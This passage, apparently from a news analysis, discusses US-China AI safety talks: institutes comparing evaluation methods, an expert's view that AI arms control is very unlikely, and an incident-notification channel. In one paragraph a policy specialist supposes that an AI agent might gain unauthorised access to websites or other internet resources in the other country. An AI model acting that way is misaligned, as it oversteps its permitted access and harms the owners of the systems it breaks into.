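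An exchange of best practices could be a useful start, because the two institutes could compare their methods on a downloadable model without revealing any secrets, but it would not let either government query a model it can't already reach. A treaty looks much further away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls AI arms control "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

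The incident channel may produce evidence about a model's capabilities sooner than any test. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that one likely reason for a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. A detailed notice could show that a model had broken into a real system, even if foreigners had never been able to query the model. But the notice would arrive only after the break-in, and Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents.
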